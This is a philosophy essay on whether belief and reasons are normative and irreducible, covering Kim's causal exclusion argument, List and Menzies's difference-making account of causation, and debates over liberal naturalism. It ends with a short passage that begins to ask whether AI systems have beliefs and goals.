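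Norms that fix content lead to a regress. Suppose the woman's belief has its content because she follows a certain norm. To follow the norm, and not just happen to conform to it, she seems to need an intention to do what it requires. But that intention has content too, so to have it she would have to follow another norm, which would take another intention, and so on. If she doesn't need an intention, it is again hard to tell Brandom's implicit norms from mere regularities.

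Some normativists answer that norms can apply to people who aren't following them. A hockey player who deliberately spears an opponent isn't following the rule against spearing, but he still gets a penalty. But he presumably accepts the rules of the game as a whole, and accepting them is also a state with content. The law is a better comparison, because it applies even to people who have never heard of it. However, legislators had to be able to think before they could pass any laws, so norms that give people their first thoughts could not have started that way.

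### Ought we to believe only what is true?

Normativists have a stronger case with belief than with words, because people can easily say what they think is false but can't simply decide to believe it. Boghossian states the norm like this:

For any *p*, one ought to believe that *p* only if *p*.

He doesn't accept the converse, that we ought to believe everything that is true. Nobody is at fault for having no opinion about how many people were in Parma at six this morning.

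Boghossian thinks this norm is part of what belief is. Suppose someone tells us that Ebenezer believes that the climber George Mallory reached the summit of Everest. On his view, we don't understand what we've been told unless we understand that Ebenezer ought to believe that Mallory reached the summit only if Mallory did. By contrast, we can understand what it is for Mallory to have reached the summit without having any idea of "ought". The norm also applies to Ebenezer whatever he wants.

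The alternative is that truth is a demand we make on believers. Driving would be the same activity without speed limits, whereas nobody could castle without the rules of chess. Philosophers such as Papineau, Dretske and Paul Horwich think that the truth norm is more like a speed limit. On their view, the woman ought to have a true belief about the shop because she wants bread. Papineau (1999), in *Normativity and Judgement*, allows that an "ought" of moral value may still need explaining, but points out that moral value raises the same difficulty everywhere, not only in judgment.

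Boghossian's formula has the same weakness as the "only if" version of the simple argument. If the shop is shut, the formula implies that the woman has no obligation to believe that it is open, but not that she ought not to believe it. Whiting again suggests using "may". Wedgwood proposes that if someone considers whether *p*, she ought to believe that *p* if and only if *p* is true. This forbids false beliefs about the questions people consider, but doesn't require them to consider questions about Parma.

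Glüer and Wikforss's deeper objection is that nobody could use the norm to decide what to believe. To apply it, the woman would first have to settle whether the shop is open, and by then she would already have a belief about it. Whether she concluded that it was open or shut, she would take the norm to require the belief she already had, so it would never lead her to change her mind.

Boghossian would answer that the truth norm guides people indirectly. We ought to believe what the evidence supports *because* we ought to believe only what is true, and the woman can use the notice as evidence. This is plausible, but the truth norm then only explains why evidence matters. Papineau can explain that too, at least for people who want to know the truth.

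If someone said, "I can see that the shop is shut, but I believe it's open," we would doubt that they really believed it was open, rather than accuse them of breaking a rule. This suggests that beliefs are by nature sensitive to what the believer takes to be true. But a reductionist could include this description of how beliefs work in an account of their causal role. The description is hard to get exactly right, as Michael Smith found when he tried to define belief by how it responds to perception. Still, the example gives us no reason to add a claim about how beliefs ought to work.

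Even if belief is normative, content might not be. The woman can believe that the shop is open, hope that it is, or fear that it is. The content is the same each time, but a hope that turns out to be false isn't defective. So the norm seems to come from believing and not from what she believes. In 2003 Boghossian tried to connect the two by arguing that nobody could understand what content is without first understanding its role in belief, and that we need the concept of belief to have the concept of desire. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that children acquire the concept of desire first. In his later paper Boghossian attributes the norms to the attitudes themselves. Someone could then accept Millikan's theory of content and still think that belief is subject to an irreducible norm.

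### If the anti-normativists are right

The placement problem was partly about how the woman's belief could be mistaken and partly about how she could have had a reason to doubt it. Anti-normativists separate these questions. If being mistaken is just being false, the natural sciences may be able to describe it, provided they can describe content. But the anti-normativists' argument doesn't show that the sciences can describe reasons. Parfit and Scanlon's arguments that reasons are irreducible don't rely on any view about content.

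So a liberal naturalist could concede that beliefs are reducible and still insist that facts about what people ought to believe are not. This is a weaker claim than De Caro's. Brandom couldn't settle for it, and McDowell would find it difficult to, since he thinks that having concepts involves being able to respond to reasons.

Content may also be irreducible for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. Reductionists still have to solve the finitude and error problems, which can be stated without an "ought". In 2015 Boghossian argued from the finitude problem that if there are definite facts about what people mean, those facts can't even supervene on facts that don't involve meaning. That goes further than De Caro, who accepts supervenience. Davidson's argument against strict laws connecting minds and brains could also still hold, since rationality could help determine what people believe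 even if nobody ought to be rational.

Boghossian now thinks that the hardest problem is how meaning can *justify* what we say. When someone sees a lime and calls it "green", what they mean by the word gives them a reason to use it rather than another. A mere disposition to say "green" wouldn't. He doesn't think that this makes meaning normative, because perception also justifies beliefs, and we can understand what it is to see a lime without understanding any norms. But we know roughly how perception justifies beliefs, by presenting the world as being a certain way. Boghossian can only suggest that understanding a word gives us something similar, an intuition that the word fits. He admits that this is no more than a hint of an answer, and non-reductionists need a full one as much as reductionists do.

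## Can irreducible reasons cause anything?

A thirsty woman reaches for a glass of water because she wants a drink. A physiologist could explain the movement of her arm by the nerve cells that fired and the muscles that contracted. If these physical events are enough to move her arm, and her desire is something additional to them, it is hard to see what the desire contributes.

"Reason" has two relevant meanings. The holiday notice was a reason in Scanlon's sense, and he doesn't say that such reasons cause anything. But people also call someone's beliefs and desires her reasons for acting, and these seem to cause what she does. The problem arises for anyone who thinks beliefs and desires are irreducible, whether or not they think so because of norms.

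### Kim's argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that irreducible mental states have nothing left to do. Let D be the woman's desire for a drink, and N1 the state of her brain that realises the desire on this occasion. The argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* discusses in detail, goes roughly like this:

1. D causes the woman's arm to move.
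2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. (This is the *closure of the physical*.)
3. So the movement of her arm has a sufficient physical cause, which we can take to be N1.
4. D is distinct from N1 and from every other physical state.
5. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause and simultaneous with it also causes the event, unless two independent causes happen to coincide.
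6. People's actions don't regularly have two independent causes.
7. So D doesn't cause her arm to move.

Step 5 allows exceptions, such as a house that burns down because lightning strikes just as someone drops a lit match.

The conclusion contradicts step 1, but steps 1 to 4 are consistent with one another. They imply only that the movement has two causes, since closure guarantees a physical cause without ruling out others. The contradiction arises when we add steps 5 and 6. Some philosophers use a stronger version of closure, on which physical events have *only* physical causes. That version conflicts directly with steps 1 and 4, but a non-reductionist has little reason to accept it.

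Kim's own solution was to give up step 4. According to *The Exclusion Problem Reconsidered* (2023), he thought that mental causes are just physical causes under a different description. If D is N1, there is only one cause and no conflict.

Giving up step 1 leads to *epiphenomenalism*, the view that mental states have causes but no physical effects. If they had no mental effects either, it would be hard to see how anyone could learn anything by reasoning. A machine that strings sentences together at random might print a valid argument after a million invalid ones, but it wouldn't have worked anything out, because the premises wouldn't have caused it to print the conclusion. Likewise, if the woman's beliefs caused nothing, she wouldn't have worked out that the shop door was locked.

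Another option is to reject closure, as Lynne Rudder Baker argued we should if it threatens our ordinary explanations. A common argument for closure from conservation laws is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) points out that these laws don't limit which kinds of energy exist, so they would permit a special mental energy as long as the total stayed the same. The better argument is that physicists and physiologists have never needed a separate mental cause to fill a gap in their explanations. Anyone who rejects closure has to expect such gaps, and nobody has found one in the nerves of the arm.

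Most non-reductionists therefore reject step 5. Kim defends it partly by saying that it would be an incredible coincidence if billions of people's actions all had two causes. This is a good objection to souls that act independently of brains, but a weak one here, because D supervenes on the physical facts and so it is no accident that D is present when N1 is. Another defence is that if N1 already does all the pushing needed to move the arm, D would either push it too far or have nothing to push, but this assumes that causes work by pushing.

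### Green pears

Davidson can reject step 4, at least for events, because he holds that the woman's coming to want a drink is an event in her brain. But his strict laws cover that event only under its physical descriptions. Critics concluded that the event moves her arm only because of its physical properties, and that its being a desire is irrelevant.

Ted Honderich made this charge in 1982 with an example about pears, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some green French pears make a grocer's scale read one pound. The pears cause the reading, but their colour and nationality have nothing to do with it. Honderich thought that, on Davidson's view, mental properties are likewise irrelevant to what mental events cause.

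Davidson replied in "Thinking Causes" (1993) that there is "no room for a concept of 'cause as'", because causation relates two events however we describe them. A French pear that weighs less than something else doesn't weigh less *as* a pear or *as* something French. For Davidson, asking whether the event moved the woman's arm as a desire or as a brain state is like asking whether it did so as described in English or in German. Explanations, however, depend on descriptions, so we can still explain why she reached for the glass by mentioning her desire.

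Honderich's argument also has a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* notes that Davidson can agree that an event must have physical properties to cause anything. It doesn't follow that the event has its effects *only* by virtue of those properties. For example, a candidate has to be registered to win an election, but registration isn't why she wins.

Still, we want to say that the weight of the pears matters to the scale and that their colour doesn't. Davidson can say this only about how we explain the reading, not about what causes it. Stueber thinks the reply makes Davidson's position consistent but separates it from scientific practice. Doctors want to know why the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* can cause ulcers in the acid of the stomach, not just that it caused one in a certain patient. To answer, they have to say which properties of the bacterium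 matter. If it makes sense to ask this about bacteria, it also makes sense to ask which properties of a desire matter to what it causes.

### What makes the difference

One natural answer is that a property matters if things would have gone differently without it. Christian List and Peter Menzies developed a version of this answer in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, a year before Menzies's chapter "Reasons and Causes Revisited" appeared in *Naturalism and Normativity*. They use an example from Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things sees a crimson target and pecks. Kim's principle implies that the target's redness didn't cause the peck, because its being crimson was enough. But this seems wrong, since the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet target too.

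Being enough for an effect is therefore different from making a difference to it. On List and Menzies's definition, F makes a difference to G if two things are true in all relevantly similar situations:

- If F is present, G is present.
- If F is absent, G is absent.

The two conditions exclude causes that are too general or too specific. Suppose a drug cures people at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. Taking more than 50 mg fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have cured him. Taking exactly 150 mg fails the second, because he would also have recovered on 200 mg. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference.

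Suppose that two brain states, N1 and N2, can each realise the woman's desire for a drink, and that each would lead her to reach for the glass. She is in fact in N1.

| Candidate cause | If it is present, does she reach? | If it had been absent, would she still have reached? | Does it make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Yes | No | Yes |
| N1 | Yes | Possibly, because N2 might have occurred instead | No |

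The brain state N1 is enough to make her reach, as causal closure requires, but her desire D makes the difference to whether she reaches. If List and Menzies are right, the desire can exclude the brain state as a cause, whereas Kim had argued that the brain state excludes the desire.

Strictly speaking, N1 is then not a cause, and some critics object that this violates closure. Non-reductionists can restate closure as the claim that every physical event has a physical *sufficient* condition. The success of physiology seems to support this version as well as it supports the original.

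### When the desire wins

The result depends on what happens in the situations most similar to the actual one. D makes a difference if the woman reaches in all of the most similar situations where she has the desire, and in none of the most similar situations where she lacks it. N1 fails to make a difference if, in at least one of the most similar situations without N1, she still has the desire and still reaches. There are three main possibilities:

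- N2 might easily have occurred instead of N1, and would also have led her to reach. Then D makes the difference and N1 doesn't.
- N2 might just as easily have occurred, but would not have led her to reach. Then having the desire isn't enough, and N1 makes the difference. A pigeon that has learned to peck only at crimson is a similar case.
- She would have reached in all the most similar situations where she had the desire, but without N1 she would either have lost the desire or had it in a form that didn't make her reach. Then D and N1 both make a difference.

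So whether a brain state excludes a desire as a cause, or the reverse, depends on how the particular system works. Kim had thought his principle followed from the nature of causation.

List and Menzies think the first possibility is the usual one, because we expect causal claims to hold despite small changes in the circumstances. David Lewis imagined writing a letter that gets one candidate a job. A rival then takes a job in a distant city, where she marries and has children, and one of her descendants eventually dies. Without the letter, that descendant would never have lived, and so would never have died. Yet we hesitate to say that the letter caused the death, because almost any change along the way would have broken the connection. By contrast, firing a large bullet at someone from close range would kill them in nearly any circumstances. If wanting a drink is a cause of this second kind,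 the woman will still reach for it despite small changes in her nerve cells.

There is some evidence for this. Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes intentions to reach for things. A computer program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5% of the time. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average, so the precise sequence on one occasion is too specific to be what made the monkey reach for one target rather than another.

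But the average firing rate is also a physical property, and it may pass the test just as well as the monkey's intention does. A reductionist could say that the intention *is* the pattern of average rates. The argument shows that a mental state can be a better candidate for the cause than its most detailed physical description, but not that it is better than every physical description. This matters less to a non-reductionist who has other reasons to think desires are irreducible. She only needs to show that irreducibility doesn't stop them from being causes, and under this definition the intention and the average rate could both be causes.

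List and Menzies accept that the choice of "relevantly similar" situations also depends on context. They assume, for example, that without N1 the woman would probably have been in N2, not that she would have stopped being thirsty. Other philosophers who share their general approach would change the details. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, develops an alternative from Yablo's earlier work and questions whether Kim's principle is false when applied to difference-making.

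### Is making a difference enough?

Kim would say that this changes the subject. He thought of a cause as "something that produces, or generates, or brings about its effects", and one thing can depend on another without being produced by it. We might say that if a knife had cast no shadow, it wouldn't have been there to cut the screen, but the shadow didn't cut the screen. Perhaps the woman's desire, like the shadow, doesn't produce what depends on it.

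List and Menzies can answer the example about the knife, because they don't allow us to infer a missing knife from a missing shadow. If we remove the shadow by turning off the light, the knife still cuts the screen, so the shadow makes no difference. But we can't test the desire in a similar way, because it supervenes on the physical facts, and any change that removes it must also change something physical. Kim can therefore say that the movement of her arm depends on the desire only because it depends on whatever realises the desire, and that we are crediting the desire with what the brain does.

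List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. Kim took the idea from Elizabeth Anscombe, who left it undefined. If production means only that the cause guarantees the effect in a wide range of conditions, it isn't causation. A man who takes contraceptive pills is sure not to get pregnant, but the pills make no difference. Other philosophers add that physicists no longer use the idea of production.

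Kim's argument may also prove too much. If the particles in a germ are enough to make someone ill, the argument seems to imply that the germ itself doesn't cause the illness. Most people would sooner give up the argument than the claim that germs cause disease. Kim could answer that a germ is an arrangement of particles, but De Caro, who doubts that chemistry and biology reduce to physics, couldn't accept this answer for every biological property.

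Medical researchers test for difference-making when they give a drug to one group of patients and not to another. That seems a good reason to count it as real causation, whether or not production exists as well. Beebee is confident that some reply to Kim succeeds, and thinks James Woodward's version, which is based on difference-making, is the most likely to. On this account, a person's desires don't add a force of their own to the forces in her nerves, but liberal naturalists don't need to claim that they do.

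### Explaining by reasons

Drugs and the colours of targets also make a difference, so the theory doesn't tell us what is special about acting for a reason. Other liberal naturalists start from that question. They think that when we say the woman reached for the glass because she wanted a drink, we show why doing so seemed worthwhile to her. On their view, we aren't giving another account of what set her arm in motion, so we aren't competing with the physiologist.

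This idea is older than liberal naturalism. Wilhelm Dilthey and other theorists of *Verstehen* (understanding) held that people who study human affairs aren't looking for causes. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons and Causes*, most philosophers of action rejected causal accounts of reasons until Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963. One of their arguments was that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas a reason has to make sense of the action it explains. Davidson answered that only descriptions are logically connected. The description "the cause of the fire" is logically connected with "the fire", but what it describes still caused the fire.

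Jennifer Hornsby, a contributor to *Naturalism in Question*, distinguishes a personal from an impersonal point of view. De Pinedo (2006) uses this distinction against Davidson in *Anomalous Monism: Oscillating between Dogmas*. From the personal point of view, an action is someone doing something for a reason. From the impersonal point of view, there is only a chain of nerve impulses and muscle contractions, and it is hard to say which part of it is a woman's reaching for a glass. Brain scientists don't classify events by what people are trying to do, so we have no reason to expect any event they identify to match her action.

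De Pinedo concludes that one event can cause another without a strict law covering them. John McDowell also rejects Davidson's demand for strict laws, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*. Rejecting that demand removes a premise of anomalous monism, but it doesn't answer Kim's argument, which has no premise about strict laws.

It is also not enough to say that the two kinds of explanation answer different questions. When the woman reaches for the glass, her arm moves, and it would be odd to say that her desire explained her reaching if it had nothing to do with that movement.

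### The reason she acted on

Davidson's 1963 challenge sharpens this difficulty. Suppose the woman wanted bread and also wanted to chat with the baker. Either desire would make sense of her walk to the corner, yet she may have gone only for the bread. If explaining an action just means showing that the agent had a reason for it, both explanations are equally good. Davidson's answer was that her desire for bread caused the walk and her desire to chat didn't.

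Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, objects that calling reasons causes doesn't help us determine which reasons we act on. This seems true. We would ask the woman, or notice that she took a shopping bag, rather than try to trace the causes in her brain. But Davidson can reply that he was asking what makes it true that she went for the bread, not how we find out.

A non-causalist might answer that she went for the bread because she would have stayed at home if she hadn't wanted any. List and Menzies count this kind of difference-making as causation. If they are right, a non-causalist who gives this answer has accepted that reasons are causes.

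The answer doesn't cover every case. Suppose that if the woman hadn't wanted bread, she would have gone anyway, to see the baker. She still went for the bread, but her desire for it didn't make a difference to whether she went. List and Menzies set aside cases like this, where another cause would have led to the same action. Kim's notion of production is most attractive in these cases, because we want to say that the desire for bread, not the desire to see the baker, produced her trip.

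Because she went for the bread, she would have turned back on hearing that it had sold out, even if the baker was there. Non-causalists could say that this wider pattern of what she did and would have done is what it means to go for the bread, and interpretationists should welcome that view. But the pattern consists largely of facts about how her behaviour depends on what she wants and believes, so it is hard to describe without accepting that her desires make a difference.

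Davidson's own answer is also incomplete, as he showed with an example. A climber holding a companion on a rope wants to be rid of the dangerous weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that the rope slips from his hands. His belief and desire would make sense of letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he didn't do it for that reason. Davidson said that reasons must cause an action "in the right way", and despaired of saying what the right way is.

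Difference-making doesn't solve this problem, because the climber would have held on if he hadn't had the desire. Stueber reports that the problem has led some philosophers to revive non-causal accounts. He agrees with Davidson that reasons must be causes, but thinks it is a mistake to look at the chain between the desire and the hand to find the right way for a reason to cause an action. On his view, a desire counts as a reason only through its connections with the rest of what a person thinks, and we grasp those connections by imagining ourselves in the person's position. That may be how we tell that the climber's hands slipped, but it is less clear that it explains what makes slipping different from letting go on purpose. The example shows that a desire can cause an action without being the reason for it, but not that wanting bread could be the woman's reason for going to the shop if it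 played no part in getting her there.

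## Is there stable ground between natural science and the supernatural?

Suppose the woman's desire for a drink does make a difference to whether she reaches for the glass. A critic may still doubt that anyone who calls the desire irreducible is a naturalist. The philosopher Ram Neta argued that liberal naturalism is incoherent, because it always turns into one of the two positions it was meant to avoid. Friedman (2023), in *Responses to Naturalism*, summarises the objection. For the woman's reason to doubt that the shop was open, it goes roughly like this:

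1. Either this reason reduces to something the natural sciences recognise, or it doesn't.
2. If it does, liberal naturalism is just scientific naturalism.
3. If it doesn't, the reason is outside nature, and liberal naturalism is a kind of supernaturalism.
4. So liberal naturalism isn't a third position.

Barry Stroud described a similar pressure in 1996, in a passage that the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology quotes. Naturalists who keep adding things to "nature" end up with a word that excludes very little, while those who keep it strict are tempted to distort or deny what they set out to explain. Stroud thought a position between these extremes was hard to hold, whereas Neta thinks no such position exists.

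### What makes something supernatural

Mario De Caro and Alberto Voltolini reject step 3 in "Is Liberal Naturalism Possible?", their chapter in *Naturalism and Normativity*. On their definition, something beyond the reach of science is supernatural only if it also contradicts what scientists know.

*Il migliore dei naturalismi possibili* (De Caro and Voltolini, 2009) describes two marks of the supernatural. One is the power to break laws of nature, as an angel might by stopping a falling stone. The other is being knowable only through abilities that don't fit the scientific view of the world, such as mystical illumination or talking with the dead. The woman's reason has neither mark. A notice can count against a belief without breaking any law of physics, and she can see that it does just by reading it and thinking.

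This is a good answer to the claim that whatever is irreducible must be supernatural. It doesn't affect step 2, but De Caro and Voltolini don't need it to, because they would accept any reduction that works.

However, the reply depends on a definition, and Neta could object that the definition counts too much as natural. G. E. Moore denied that goodness was a natural property, yet goodness as he described it doesn't break any laws of nature. So the definition has to exclude much of what isn't natural through its condition about knowledge. De Caro and Voltolini use this condition to exclude things that never interfere with the world, such as the eternal, unchanging Being of the Greek philosopher Parmenides. But reasons in Scanlon's sense may not cause anything either, and a critic can ask how we know about them. Scanlon says that we think carefully about what counts in favour of what. That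 requires no special power, but it doesn't explain why careful thought should get such matters right.

### Is this dualism again?

Descartes believed in two kinds of substance. Property dualists believe in only one, but they think some things have both physical properties and mental properties that don't reduce to them. This sounds very much like De Caro's view, so a critic can say that liberal naturalists are still dualists, even though they reject the soul.

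Liberal naturalists differ greatly from Descartes in giving up the soul. They deny that the mind is a separate thing that could exist without a body. For them, a living human being thinks about the shop, and no thinker would remain if she died. But they agree with Descartes that even a complete description of matter in motion leaves out something about her thoughts, and that we can learn some things about the mind by reflection, without experiments.

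David Chalmers, the best-known property dualist today, calls his theory of consciousness "naturalistic dualism". Raleigh (2024), in *The Emptiness of Naturalism*, describes his comparison with electricity. Physicists tried and failed to explain electricity and magnetism as mechanical effects, so James Clerk Maxwell introduced new basic laws for them. Chalmers thinks we need new basic laws for consciousness too, and that accepting them only means "our picture of nature has expanded".

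De Caro is further from Descartes than Chalmers is. For Chalmers, the laws connecting brains with consciousness could have been different, so there could have been a world physically just like ours in which nobody was conscious. De Caro says that physically identical worlds *necessarily* match in every mental respect. But this leaves him with more to explain, because he can't appeal to a law, as Chalmers can, to explain why mental facts go along with physical ones, and he also denies that the mental facts reduce to the physical ones.

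Liberal naturalists can add that they believe in more than two kinds of property. If chemical and biological properties don't reduce to those of particles either, mental properties are one irreducible kind among many. A critic may answer that this just adds more dualisms. But hardly anyone is alarmed by a "dualism" of acids and particles, so the critic has to explain why the mental case is worse. Elisabeth could object to Descartes that it is hard to see how a soul moves a body. The nearest equivalent objection to irreducible properties is Kim's exclusion argument. If liberal naturalists can answer Kim, being called property dualists does them little harm.

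The charge fits De Caro better than it fits some of his allies. Price, for example, doesn't think we need to find a property that the word "reason" stands for, so he has no second set of properties to defend.

### Do irreducible reasons pass De Caro's test?

De Caro concedes that Descartes's dualism and creationism are compatible with science in the strict logical sense, since neither has to break a scientific law. This weakens the reply to Neta, according to which the power to break laws is a mark of the supernatural, because that mark can't be the reason for excluding souls and a creator if they don't need to have it.

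So De Caro also relies on his broader reading, on which we shouldn't add new things where scientists already have good explanations. De Caro and Voltolini had put the idea more exactly in 2009, when they wrote that a good theory should accept *all and only* the things that are indispensable for explaining its data. Adding a designer to the theory of natural selection would be accepting too much, while explaining the statues on Easter Island by wind and erosion would be accepting too little, because it leaves out the sculptors. De Caro and Voltolini think that scientific naturalists also accept too little when they explain the mind.

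Beliefs and desires do fairly well on this test. De Caro and Voltolini count anything that really increases our understanding as an explanation, and they borrow an example from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. If we described a religious procession only as bodies changing position, we would not understand what was going on. We would also need to know what the people in it believe and intend.

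It is harder to say whether reasons in Scanlon's sense pass, because the result depends on what we are trying to explain. Suppose we want to explain why the woman began to doubt that the shop was open. A psychologist can say that she read the notice, understood it, and tends to change her mind when she reads such things. The explanation doesn't have to mention that the notice was a *good* reason for doubt. If we want to explain why she *should* have doubted, we can hardly avoid mentioning reasons, but a scientific naturalist may deny that there is any need to explain why she should have.

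Explanations that appeal to reasons might also seem to fail because they are circular. De Caro and Voltolini reject the explanation that it rains because Jupiter wants it to, if all we can say about Jupiter is that he makes it rain. Similarly, it would explain nothing to say that the woman should have doubted because she had a reason to, if all we can say about a reason is that it makes it the case that someone should doubt. But we can also say that the notice said the shop was closed for the holiday, and that shopkeepers seldom post such notices when they mean to open. These facts explain why she should have doubted, and we can describe them without using the word "reason". A critic could accept this and conclude that only the facts about notices and shopkeepers are indispensable. Scanlon would reply that those facts explain why she should have doubted only because they count in favour of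 doubt.

Liberal naturalists' better argument is that the test is itself a norm for what we should accept, given what we are trying to explain. Someone who uses it to exclude reasons is therefore saying that we have a reason not to believe in them. This shows that nobody can use the test to get rid of reasons altogether. It doesn't show that reasons are irreducible, since the norm behind the test might reduce to something else.

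### Three ways to fit the descriptions together

Even if reasons pass, De Caro still has to solve the reconciliation problem. Each of his three answers affects how well liberal naturalism can resist Neta's dilemma and the charge of dualism.

**Two unrelated perspectives.** In the collection that Friedman reviews, Giuseppina D'Oro defends a view similar to that of Strawson, Bilgrami and Macarthur. Following R. G. Collingwood, she says that we explain actions by their purposes and events by their causes. In her view, naturalists think that supernaturalism is the only alternative because they assume that one science must describe everything that exists. Without that assumption, Neta's first step no longer seems to cover every relevant possibility. But this doesn't remove De Caro's worry about parallel dimensions. The notice is both a piece of paper with ink on it and a reason for doubt, and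 someone who accepts D'Oro's view seems unable to explain why it wouldn't have been that reason if the ink had formed different words.

**Emergence.** De Caro finds Dupré's answer unsatisfying because it leaves the new properties unexplained. One suggestion he mentions as promising is to ask how such properties arise over time instead of how they relate to the parts at a single moment. For example, we might learn more by watching a child begin to ask for reasons than by comparing an adult's reasons with her neurons. He also points out that emergent properties are supposed to come from a complex thing's internal organisation, whereas what someone believes can depend on almost anything in the physical world. However well we understood how the woman's brain was organised, we would still have to look at the shop to learn whether her belief was true.

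Scientific naturalists complain that global supervenience is too weak to account for the unity of the world. De Caro replies that they are repeating their own view that everything must trace back to the lowest level, and he doesn't regard the complaint as a real problem. But supervenience does little to answer Neta, since even Moore could accept it.

De Caro's problem also includes how to settle conflicts between the two descriptions, and none of the three answers provides a method. Suppose the woman says she went out because she wanted bread, but a psychologist has evidence that the real cause was the smell of coffee from next door. Supervenience implies only that whichever explanation is true depends on the physical facts. De Caro thinks scientists often, but not always, have the last word in such conflicts. That is sensible, but it means we have to decide each case on its merits.

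### Is liberal naturalism too liberal?

The philosopher Daniel Hutto agrees with liberal naturalists that the natural sciences can't describe everything real, but worries that they haven't said clearly enough what they exclude. If the supernatural is whatever conflicts with science, they need to say whether they mean today's science or a finished science of the future. *Which Naturalism* raises a related difficulty for Dupré, who wants to exclude whatever isn't "empirically grounded". Some of the best scientific theories have only a distant connection with anything we can observe, so a rule loose enough to admit them may also admit religious claims.

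Macarthur defines a supernatural being as, roughly, something superhuman and unobservable that people posit as a cause without good scientific support. Hutto tests this definition against the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's reports that wisdom can pass from the warm heart of a dead Tibetan lama to other people, and that rainbows appeared at the cremations of two lamas. Rosch presents these as things people witnessed, not as hidden causes posited to explain something else. The definition therefore doesn't cover them, although most naturalists would want to exclude them.

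Hutto's remedy is what he calls *relaxed naturalism*, on which philosophers use their own tools alongside the sciences to decide what belongs to nature. One tool is Ockham's razor, the rule against positing more than we need. Another is what Danièle Moyal-Sharrock calls "Wittgenstein's razor", which cuts away ideas that come from taking a figure of speech too literally. For example, talking about having things "in mind" can lead us to think of the mind as a container full of private objects. Hutto suspects that the idea of wisdom passing from one person to another has a similar source. He adds that we can be suspicious of reports like Rosch's even before anyone investigates them, because they are so far from what most people experience.

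This gives liberal naturalists more resources, and it seems right that not every mistaken belief began as a failed scientific theory. But reductionists can use Wittgenstein's razor too. We speak of *having* reasons, *weighing* them and placing them in a *space*, and a reductionist could say that belief in irreducible reasons comes from taking these expressions too literally. Liberal naturalists can answer that "She should have read the notice" contains no such metaphor but is still a criticism. That is true, but it brings back the question of what makes the criticism correct, which applying the razor doesn't settle.

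The appeal to common experience also has limits. Very few people have seen a meteorite fall, and reports of stones from the sky once sounded absurd. Hutto can accept this, since he treats an unusual report as suspicious but not necessarily false. But then we need further evidence to tell meteorites from miracles, and for events like these it will mostly come from scientists.

### Dropping the word

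Raleigh, who contributed to De Caro and Macarthur's 2022 handbook, now thinks that philosophers should stop using the word "naturalism" in serious theorising. He argues that there is no interesting difference between a false supernatural theory and any other false theory, or between a supernatural theory that turned out to be true and any other true theory.

Raleigh asks us to imagine that researchers prove that ghosts exist. One theorist concludes that nature includes ghosts, and another that reality includes more than nature. They might also disagree about something substantial, such as whether ghosts consist of familiar particles. But if they disagree only about whether to call ghosts natural, Raleigh thinks their disagreement isn't substantial.

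He goes through other standard examples in the same way:

- Some religious philosophers say that God is outside nature, while others, such as Fiona Ellis, say that God is part of it.
- David Lewis thought that other possible worlds are as real as ours, though nothing connects them with it in space or time. David Papineau says that such worlds can't fit into a naturalist's ontology.
- W. V. Quine, often considered the model of a strict naturalist, accepted abstract numbers because he thought scientific theories couldn't do without them.

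Raleigh thinks the only interesting question in each case is whether the thing exists. He thinks naturalism about *methods* is empty too. If it means we should use only the methods scientists have now, it is almost certainly false, because they will discover others. If it means we should use whatever methods turn out to work, nobody disagrees with it.

De Caro and Voltolini could reply that they have given "supernatural" a meaning by connecting it with breaking the laws of nature. But if ghosts passed through walls, physicists would probably conclude that they had been wrong about the laws. If the true laws have no exceptions, nothing real can break them. If we instead mean the laws that scientists accept today, any discovery that overturned one would count as supernatural. Some of Newton's contemporaries thought that gravity was spooky. We could reserve "supernatural" for things that act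 on the world without following any pattern at all, since scientists might be unable to study them even in principle. That would be a real difference, but as Raleigh says about other proposed definitions, we could state it just as well without the word.

Raleigh's argument therefore seems mostly right about the word. Without the labels, Neta's dilemma is only that reasons either reduce to something the natural sciences describe or don't, which everyone can accept. Neta can no longer object to irreducible reasons merely by calling them supernatural, and has to explain what is wrong with them. But liberal naturalists also can't recommend their view on the grounds that it is a form of naturalism, and they have to argue against souls and miracles one at a time.

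Dropping the word also makes it harder to claim that either side wins by default. De Caro discusses the objection that the burden is on liberal naturalists to show that the natural sciences could never account for reasons. He answers that one could just as well ask scientific naturalists to show that those sciences can. Raleigh's approach supports him, because it involves no general presumption for or against reduction. Someone might reasonably think that colours reduce to the way surfaces reflect light but that numbers don't reduce to anything. Explaining heat or heredity may make us hopeful about explaining belief, but it can't settle whether we will succeed.

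Raleigh thinks most of the remaining questions about particular things depend on causation. If something irreducible has effects, we have to ask whether physical causes were already enough to produce them. If it has no effects, we have to ask how we could know about it. The first question applies mainly to beliefs and desires, and the best answer so far is that they make a difference to what people do. The second applies mainly to reasons as Scanlon understands them. It also applies to numbers, yet people are far more certain that 5 + 7 = 12 than of any theory of how they know it. That makes it reasonable to trust some judgments about reasons without such a theory. The comparison is less helpful when careful people disagree about what someone had reason to do, because they have nothing like a calculation to settle it.

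## Do AI systems have beliefs and goals on accounts based on representation and interpretation?

Neither Dretske's account of belief nor Dennett's requires a believer to be alive. Whether today's AI systems have beliefs and goals on accounts like these is therefore partly a factual matter. One source of confusion is the word "objective", which people use for three different things:

- The *designer's purpose* is what the people who build a system want it for, such as answering customers' questions.
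- The *training objective* is the quantity that a learning procedure adjusts the system to improve.
- A *goal of the system's own* would be a state that guides what it does, as wanting bread guides the woman to the shop.

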